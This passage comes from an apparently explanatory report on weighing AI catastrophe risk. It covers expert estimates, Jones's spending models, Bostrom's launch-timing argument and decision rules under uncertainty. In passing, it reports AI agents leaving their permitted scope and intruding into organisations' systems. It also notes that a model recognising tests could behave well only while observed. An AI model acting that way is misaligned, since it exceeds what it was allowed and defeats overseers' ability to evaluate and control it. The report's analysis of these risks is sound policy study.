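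The method also assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate. This suits car accidents better than AI agents, because companies replace their models every few months and a flaw in one model can cause many incidents in the same week. The method excludes slowly changing risks by design, so it would miss the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. An expected annual loss is also an odd measure of a permanent loss of control, because an insurer can recover from a bad year by collecting premiums in later years, which would be impossible after such a loss.

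### The sceptics' case against the numbers

A sceptic can accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still reject the estimates of catastrophe. In every real case, people eventually stopped the agents. To cause a permanent loss of control, an AI system would need to obtain resources, keep running despite determined efforts to switch it off, and defeat every attempt at recovery. No incident has shown a system doing this, so people who estimate the probabilities of these steps have only arguments to base them on.

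The Delphi study gives further grounds for scepticism. Its experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigation. They also thought that, with mitigation, environmental harm from AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe (12 per cent) than AI pursuing its own goals (9 per cent). Perhaps they were thinking of the $100 billion threshold, which a gradual harm could reach. But substantial estimates for every risk may reflect how worried the experts are, or how people respond when asked to divide 100 points among five boxes.

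Nobody can check the estimates, either, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the record of floods that an insurer can use to test a flood model. Jackson and colleagues concede that a risk model never tested against outcomes cannot be shown to be valid, but add that waiting for those outcomes would defeat the purpose of the model.

These objections are a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but they do not support a figure of zero. An official who leaves loss of control out of the calculation is treating its probability as zero, with no more evidence than the experts have for 17 per cent. A sceptic who thinks the true chance is one in a million should say so and explain which step in the chain is so unlikely, so that the explanation can be tested in the same way as everyone else's.

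The sceptic's case is also much stronger against a permanent loss of control than against a serious accident. A serious accident requires only that an agent leave its scope, reach something important and do great damage before people react. The agent does not have to resist every effort to recover. Agents have repeatedly left their scope. They have also reached the computers of real organisations, and OpenAI took a week to connect the July intrusion with its own agents. No agent has yet done great damage, but that may be partly because of which organisations the agents attacked and what they were trying to do there.

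A company can test parts of a risk model even when it cannot test the whole. It can record how often its agents exceed their permissions per thousand hours of work, and run drills to see how quickly staff detect and stop an agent. It can also vary each assumption to see which ones change the answer, and spend its research budget on those. Jackson and colleagues recommend such partial checks, but warn that an internally consistent model can still be wrong.

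On present evidence, further contained incidents are close to certain if companies keep using agents as they did in 2026. A serious accident is plausible enough to include in any assessment of an agent with access to important systems, and an assessor might estimate its probability to within about a factor of ten. None of the three methods gives a probability of permanent loss of control that deserves much confidence, whether the figure is reassuring or alarming.

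### Reporting a range that a decision can use

To make a usable estimate, the assessor should first specify the degree of loss of control, the system or group of systems, the period, and the safeguards assumed to be in place. Otherwise, "a 5 per cent risk of losing control" could mean a 5 per cent chance that an agent sends an unauthorised email or a 5 per cent chance of human extinction.

Jackson and colleagues advise using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and reporting where the models disagree. The models may give very different probabilities but rank the options in the same order, and that ranking is often enough to make a decision. The direction of the likely error also matters. A risk estimate that is probably too low can still help a company choose between two safeguards, but a regulator who uses it to declare a system safe could make a terrible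 mistake.

In the earlier housing example, the chatbot with staff checking its refusals is worth $250,000 a year, leaving aside loss of control, while the simpler form with more caseworkers is worth $200,000. A loss of control would cost $20 million, so the chatbot is the better option only if the chance of losing control is below 0.25 per cent a year.

Suppose the agency obtains three estimates of that chance: 0.03 per cent from a fault tree that treats the conditions as independent, 0.2 per cent from the same tree with the conditions connected, and 1 per cent from a panel of experts. The mean, 0.41 per cent, favours the form, but the median, 0.2 per cent, favours the chatbot. If the assessor reported only one of these figures, an arbitrary choice of statistic would decide between the form and the chatbot without the officials knowing.

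It would be better to tell the officials that the estimates range from 0.03 to 1 per cent, that the chatbot is worth buying if the risk is below 0.25 per cent, and that the disagreement is mainly about whether staff would notice the problem in time. They could then run a drill to find out. They could also require a second person to approve every large payment. If this cost $20,000 a year and cut the largest possible loss from $20 million to $1 million, the chatbot would remain the better choice until the chance of losing control reached 3 per cent. All three estimates are below that, so the officials would no longer need to know which is right.

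## Weighing catastrophe against growth and longer lives

The housing agency could limit its largest loss by having a second person approve payments. Nobody can limit the loss from an AI system that kills everyone, and the gains that some people hope for, such as very fast growth and cures for most diseases, are also much larger than the agency's. Economists and philosophers have weighed these losses and gains in a single calculation. In some of these calculations a 2 per cent risk of extinction is too high, while in others a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Most of the difference comes from what they assume people would gain.

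### The price of a 1 per cent risk of death

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, for instance when they set safety rules. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

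The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 1 per cent of $10 million to each person, or $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 per cent of GDP per person. That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and they would pay half as much to remove half of it. Jones concludes that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

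The formula uses each person's probability of death, which can be far lower than the probability of a catastrophe. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of AI pursuing its own goals and causing a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, but a million deaths counted as a catastrophe. A 17 per cent chance of a million deaths among the world's eight billion people would give each person a 0.002 per cent risk of death, and avoiding that risk would be worth about $210 per person. Avoiding a 17 per cent chance of extinction would be worth $1.7 million per person.

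None of this depends on the welfare of people not yet born. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which Jones cites, that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk even if it gives future generations no weight. Suppose a country of 300 million people considers a $30 billion AI safety programme, or $100 per person. At a value of $10 million per life, the programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000.

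The programme also has to compete with other ways of saving lives. If road safety work saves one life for every $2 million spent, the same $30 billion would save 15,000 people. To match that, the AI programme would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure such a small change, so officials would have to judge whether the programme could plausibly achieve it.

### How much safety the money buys

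Jones builds a model to find the best level of spending. Its main equation is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *s* is the share of income people spend on safety, *η* the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* the risk, and *V* the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones suggests 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 as cautious values, which give about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

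He then makes effectiveness depend on how much people have already spent. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best level falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP a year.

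Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The average answer was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1 per cent. A third gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These results appear to contain a units error, at least in the March 2025 draft. Jones estimates that half of the risk can be removed, and that removing all of that half is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 158 per cent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half, so people would pay about four times what the safety is worth to them. The model seems to measure spending as a share of a ten-year period but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life by a factor of ten.

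If both use the same units, Jones's answers hold only for risks ten times as high:

| Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk in Jones's calculation | Risk needed in consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

If the risk is 1 per cent and Jones's other assumptions hold, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, or when money is 2.4 times as effective as he assumes.

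Large spending can still be justified after this correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures can defend spending 8 to 16 per cent of GDP. But the right amount also depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones had to guess.

### The comparison with Covid-19

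Jones also supports large spending by comparing it with the US response to the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. If a 1 per cent risk from AI is more than three times as deadly, spending a few per cent of GDP to reduce it doesn't seem excessive.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk is worth $30,000 per person, while 4 per cent of GDP is $3,400 per person. By that standard, Americans gave up too little, although a lower value per life might be right because many of the victims were old. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. The 0.3 per cent also counts people who died despite the restrictions, so it does not measure how many deaths the restrictions prevented.

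In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions its comparison with Covid-19. Covid-19 clearly killed people, and everyone knew what staying at home involved. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. He suggests climate change as another parallel, since its probabilities are easier to predict and its disasters more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on it. This is evidence of how much governments are willing to spend, but it doesn't show whether that amount is right.

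Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development. A rule that delays a model by six months might cost little public money but postpone a large benefit. An assessment of safety measures therefore has to count the benefits lost to delay, which depend on what AI would otherwise deliver.

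### Why great wealth justifies little risk

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks whether society should use a dangerous AI at all. Suppose it raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it is worth continuing. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is 12 per cent and society should stop at once.

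As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and the risk becomes harder to justify. In this example, they should stop taking it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. When a person becomes twice as rich, she values an extra dollar half as much if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

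With *γ* at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. With *γ* at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

The gap is so large because well-being has a ceiling whenever *γ* is above 1. Suppose the value of a year of life today is 6 units. With *γ* at 2, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, and people would risk losing all 6 units to get it. Ordinary growth would also bring them closer to the ceiling, leaving less for the AI to add.

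The choice of *γ* is disputed. Jones prefers values above 1, which are common in economics, partly because he finds it unappealing that at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. But Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life varies with income, and in Jones's framework their results imply a *γ* of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Those studies cover ordinary differences in income, so they are weak evidence about people who become 55 times richer. An assessor should show the result for several values, because the right one is unsettled.

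### Why longer lives justify more

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society faces the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The cut-off is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile:

| Highest acceptable risk | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
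|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* just above 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters much more than infinite wealth. Additional wealth is worth less to people the more they already have, but in this model additional years of life keep their value, apart from some discounting because they come later. Jones's main case discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. Adding the death rate brings this to 2 per cent without AI and 1.5 per cent with it, so the discounted value of a life rises from 50 years (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). People could accept a 25 per cent risk for the longer lives alone, because 75 per cent of 67 years is about 50.

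Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for infinite consumption with *γ* at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. This last figure depends on a fixed birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

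All these cut-offs compare using the AI with never using it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became known partly for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today may gain from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) even if it is very dangerous. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will probably die soon without risky surgery.

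Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He gets this from a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. He also assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live for an average of 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

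(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The inputs are rough, but death rates at that age range from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, which would move the limit only between about 97 and 98 per cent.

The limit depends on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. If success gave people only 20 extra years, or 60 in total, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. With five extra years it would be 11 per cent. But even a small chance of 1,400 years has a large effect. If a successful launch had a one in ten chance of bringing the cure and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people would have an average of 176 years and the limit would still be 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent. An assessor who used this calculation would therefore need evidence about the cure as well as the danger.

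### When to launch

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch advanced AI, rather than the artificial choice between launching immediately and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but a person with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer save enough people to make up for the deaths during that year.

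The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives these results if the risk starts at 50 per cent:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

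Bostrom then considers three factors that could shift the best launch date. Discounting future years usually favours a later launch, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, an earlier launch looks more attractive. People may also care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, which would make the gamble less appealing and favour a longer wait.

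Bostrom's most detailed model divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building it and using it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first study the system itself and use it to help them, and to slow after a year or so, once they have solved the easiest problems. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take more time before using it fully.

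The paper leaves out future generations, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warns that governments might impose a pause too early, drive AI development into secret military projects, or never lift the pause. Better computers could accumulate in the meantime, so AI would advance more abruptly when the pause ended.

### Counting people who are not yet born

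The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's omission of future generations striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped make their welfare central to the debate about extinction. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse, since he can argue for haste and, when challenged, reply that he was only exploring one point of view.

Bostrom told readers who raised similar objections online that he doesn't consider this point of view correct on its own. He thinks it may still be part of a more complete ethical view, so it is useful to know what it implies. He added that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who may live in future millennia. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

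The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on the answer to this question. Suppose there would be 100 future people for every person now alive, each living 80 years, and that extinction would prevent all of those lives. Suppose also that their lives would be the same with or without superintelligence. Extinction would then prevent another 8,000 years of life for each person now alive, and the limit would fall to 1,360/9,400, or about 14 per cent. If each year of a future person's life counts for only a tenth as much as a year for someone now alive, the limit is 62 per cent.

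Even modest concern for future generations can delay launch by years. In the case above where safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who cared only about themselves would launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 19 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent.

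Concern for the future does not require delaying AGI indefinitely, because humanity faces other threats in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed those threats against the danger of launching and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. The model also suggests that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore not reduce the danger, because they may respond by launching sooner.

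### Consent and unequal gains

A company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for himself. Häggström argues that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He proposes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

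A defender of Bostrom could reply that people also die without superintelligence, about 170,000 a day by his count, and that they never consented to die of old age. That is a fair reason to count their deaths, but it does not show that a company may take the risk on everyone else's behalf. The value of a statistical life is meant to reflect what people are willing to pay to avoid risk, so it would be odd to respect their preferences about small risks but ignore them about the largest one.

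Bostrom allows for some reluctance to gamble by using a figure from health economics for how much less people value additional years as their lives get longer. Applied to plain years of life, that figure implies that a typical person would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling the time she has left. Many people would surely refuse, which suggests that the figure is a poor guide to this decision, even if it may help in choosing between medical treatments.

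The average also leaves out differences between people. If success brings 20 extra years, someone with 5 years left gains from the launch at any risk below 80 per cent, while someone with 70 years left should refuse any risk above 22 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

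That argument assumes the poor would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average would again be 176 years and the limit 77 per cent, but the other nine would risk their lives and gain nothing. Bostrom's model also treats a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certainty of half of humanity dying. By that reasoning, killing 90 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each would be an improvement. Few people would accept this, so an assessor should report who gains and who loses as well as the average.

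Some readers objected that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A small group that controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else alive in servitude, and the basic model would count their long lives as a benefit.

### Other routes to longer lives

Superintelligence may not be the only way to cure ageing. Bostrom finds that if other medical advances sharply reduced death rates, it would be acceptable to wait longer for superintelligence. Readers complained that he doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, although the case for haste depends on that likelihood.

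Suppose medicine will deliver the same 1,400-year lifespan in 20 years without superintelligence. With a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year until then, about 61 per cent of people would live to benefit, and average life expectancy would be about 865 years. The highest acceptable risk from launching immediately would fall from 97 to 38 per cent. If the medical breakthrough had only a one in ten chance of happening, the limit would be 91 per cent.

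The same doubts apply to medicine, with or without superintelligence. Trials of a treatment for ageing would take time, and companies would then need to produce it for billions of people. For these reasons, Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates only slowly. If superintelligence faced similar delays, the people closest to death, who in his account gain most from haste, might die before receiving the treatment.

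### Whether delay makes AI safer

The advice to hurry and then pause depends on safety research being most productive once the final system exists. Bostrom plausibly argues that researchers can learn more from a real system than from guesses about one, but he offers no data on the rate of progress. If researchers need years to develop methods for inspecting and controlling AI before they can make good use of the final system, hurrying would leave them less time to do so.

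He also assumes that test results reflect a system's real behaviour. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so it has about a 51 per cent chance of passing three in a row. Even on this assumption, three passes are weak evidence of safety, and a system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass more often.

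Competition may prevent the pause altogether. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause would be one where the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, and some of the pauses he calculates to be best last for years. A longer pause would need cooperation between rivals or action by governments, which carries the dangers he lists. A developer that followed his advice to move quickly at first, but then could not pause, would launch earlier and at a higher risk than he intends.

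Calculations of the best pause can also be wrong. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's earlier model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the table of best pauses. The corrected code showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

An assessor can still calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is now 20 per cent, and success would bring 1,400 years of life, a one-year delay benefits people now alive only if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. If the 100 future people for each living person count equally, a cut of about 0.3 points is enough, or slightly more if humanity might die out from another cause during that year.

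## Deciding when the probabilities are in doubt

Most of the calculations in the previous section need a probability of catastrophe, but officials often have none they can defend. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Burnham cannot put that judgement into an expected-value formula, but he still has to decide what to do. Four rules can help: working out what must be true for a measure to be worthwhile, setting a limit on risk, avoiding the worst case, and waiting until more is known.

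### What must be true for a measure to pay

The break-even analysis of wrongful accusations also works for a measure that reduces a risk:

Required fall in probability = cost of the measure ÷ size of the loss

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion research programme to prevent an AI accident that would cost $1 trillion. The programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least one percentage point. An official who puts the chance at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent can both apply this test, despite their disagreement. An official who puts it below 1 per cent should vote against the programme, because even removing the whole risk would save less than $10 billion in expected losses.

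In October 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on this kind of reasoning, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. In it, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger consider what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Prevention makes an accident less likely, whereas a good emergency response reduces the loss if one happens, so the break-even question for emergency preparations is how likely the accident must be to justify their cost. If $10 billion of preparations would halve a $1 trillion loss, they are worth the cost when the chance of the accident is at least 2 per cent.

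The answer also depends on which accident officials have in mind. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, 2026) puts the cost at about $13 billion. The $10 billion research programme would have to lower the probability of one accident of that size by 77 percentage points to pay for itself.

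Break-even analysis suits cases where people roughly agree on the size of the loss but not on its probability. It goes wrong when officials find that the required fall in probability is small but don't ask whether the measure could achieve it. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, published in March 2026, reports how 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. They answered in early 2025, before AI agents had broken into real companies, and might be less pessimistic about the politics now. But the calculation should still account for their doubts. If a programme would cut the risk by three percentage points when it works, and has a one in five chance of working, the expected cut is 0.6 points and the programme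 fails the break-even test.

Officials can also count the same reduction twice. If the total risk is 5 per cent, at most five programmes can each lower it by a full percentage point. A ministry that approved ten, one at a time, would be paying for some reductions that could not happen.

### Limits on risk

A risk limit is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a regulator forbids an activity whatever its benefits. Makers of airliners must show that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. American nuclear regulators have long used a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Such a limit suits activities that endanger people who gain little from them, because it stops a large benefit to some people from justifying a large danger to others.

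*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI's promoters of using a supposed arms race with China to discard the safety thresholds of the nuclear age. The complaint is partly fair, since many of those promoters compare AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons. But showing that an AI system meets such a threshold is much harder than showing that a nuclear system does.

A tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a billion uses, she would need about three billion. Aviation engineers avoid running that many trials by testing parts separately. If three backup systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three fail together in about one hour in a billion. Nobody knows how to divide a large neural network into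 parts with known failure rates, and backup models may fail together, as the AI weather models tended to.

A limit expressed as a probability therefore makes officials rely again on the number they could not defend. If the developer has to prove compliance, the limit amounts to a ban until somebody invents a method of proof, but it has almost no effect if the regulator has to prove a breach.

Limits on what a system may do are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether an agent has access to a power station's controls, for example, without estimating any probability. Campaigners call these limits "red lines". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats them as thresholds for unacceptable uses, behaviours or capabilities, and recommends monitoring incidents to gather the evidence for setting and enforcing them. A 2023 proposal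 that Jackson cites would identify infrastructure in which nobody may deploy autonomous agents.

A red line also forbids good uses, including an agent that would run a power station more safely than its staff do. And a limit on each system's risk does not limit the total risk. If 20 companies each run a model with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, every company complies with a limit of 1 in 1,000 but the combined risk is about 2 per cent a year.

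### Avoiding the worst case

The strongest version of the precautionary principle would stop any activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that this version forbids everything, including precaution, because every course of action carries some risk. In *Maximin* (2020), he defends the narrower rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considers this reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', and avoiding it does not require giving up too much.

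Suppose a water company could save £2 million a year by letting an AI agent open and close its valves. In the worst case, the agent contaminates a city's water supply. If an engineer approves every change, the saving falls to £1.7 million, but the worst case is a burst pipe. The company can decide to pay £300,000 a year for the engineer without estimating how likely contamination is. If it had to give up £200 million a year instead, the third condition would fail, and the company would need some idea of how likely contamination is.

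Frontier AI meets the first two conditions more clearly than the third. Critics of precaution point out that delay has worst cases too. A country that stops developing AI may face a rival with more powerful systems and fewer safeguards, or a pandemic for which AI would have found a vaccine. If both haste and delay could conceivably lead to extinction, comparing their worst outcomes does not help people choose between them.

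RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises the US government to prepare for severe disruption while looking for practical steps that reduce risks and make the country more competitive. Better security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is one such step because it protects against both thieves and rivals. Precaution is easy to defend when it also helps the country compete, but it does not settle whether to delay a model.

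The rule also gives anyone who can imagine a disaster great power over the decision. Daniel Castro, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026), recalls the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Avoiding that worst case would have meant never switching the collider on. But physicists had good evidence against it, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets. The makers of advanced AI have no comparable record to cite. A sensible condition for using the rule is therefore that somebody has looked for evidence against the worst case and found none.

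### Waiting until more is known

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government can deploy a system now and gain 1,000 if it is safe, or lose 9,000 if it is not. If the chance that it is unsafe is 10 per cent, the expected value is

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 0

The government could instead wait and test the system, which reduces the gain from 1,000 to 900. If the tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems and pass every safe one, a dangerous system gets through only 2 per cent of the time:

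0.9 × 900 − 0.02 × 9,000 = 630

If the tests catch only 5 per cent of unsafe systems, the value of waiting is 810 − 855, or −45, which is worse than deploying immediately. Waiting has a positive value only if the tests catch more than 10 per cent.

The example began with a known chance of 10 per cent, but the same sums work for other chances:

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Deploy now | Wait, tests catch 80% | Wait, tests catch 5% |
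|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 873 | 806 |
| 5% | 500 | 765 | 428 |
| 10% | 0 | 630 | −45 |
| 20% | −1,000 | 360 | −990 |
| 40% | −3,000 | −180 | −2,880 |

With good tests, waiting is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance between about 1.4 and 33 per cent. Officials whose estimates differ by a factor of 20 could therefore agree to wait. With poor tests, waiting is never the best choice. Someone who thinks the system is probably safe should deploy it now, and someone who thinks it is too dangerous should not deploy it at all.

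So officials need to know how good the tests are, and this is also in doubt. In its November letter, reported by Head Topics, the AI Security Institute warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The tests would be even less reliable if a model could recognise that it was being tested. Tests can also fail safe systems, and if they fail a fifth of them, the value of waiting in the example falls from 630 to 468.

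A government can also learn from a staged rollout, like the one suggested earlier for the fraud tool. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that adopts a new technology sector by sector while finding out whether it causes disasters. In their model, the best path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage they may cause. Surprisingly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

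In the invented example, suppose the government uses the system in a tenth of its offices for as long as the tests would have taken, and that this trial always reveals whether the system is safe. A safe system then brings a benefit of 910 instead of 1,000, because nine-tenths of the offices have to wait. An unsafe one causes a loss of 900 instead of 9,000. The expected value is 729, which is better than waiting for tests that catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems.

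That result depends on a small trial doing only a little harm. If an agent in one office could copy itself across the internet and cause the full loss of 9,000, the value of the trial would be −81. Gradual adoption is therefore a good rule for fraud tools and chatbots, whose damage grows with the number of cases they handle. It offers much less protection against a permanent loss of control, which could begin in a single laboratory.

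### Testing a choice against five futures

The four rules still need some description of what might happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, gives officials five:

- *Slow Burn*: AI progress slows, few organisations adopt it, and security measures contain most harms.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows, but AI is widely available, and security measures struggle to contain the harms.
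- *Augmented Growth*: progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy*: progress continues, AI displaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and systems whose aims differ from people's pose severe risks.

The original exercise combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 possible futures. Implausible ones were removed, and experts then chose the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, about jobs, and gives no likelihoods. An official who gave each future a 20 per cent chance would be inventing probabilities that the Government Office for Science deliberately left out.

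The scenarios also assume no new action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. Suppose a department is considering a fraud tool. It could sign a ten-year contract at a fixed price and dismiss its investigators, or sign for one year at a time and keep them. These invented figures give the gain each year compared with using no tool:

| £ million a year | Ten years, no investigators | One year, investigators kept |
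|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | −1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | −6 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | 6 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 8 | 5 |
| Take-Off | −20 | −2 |

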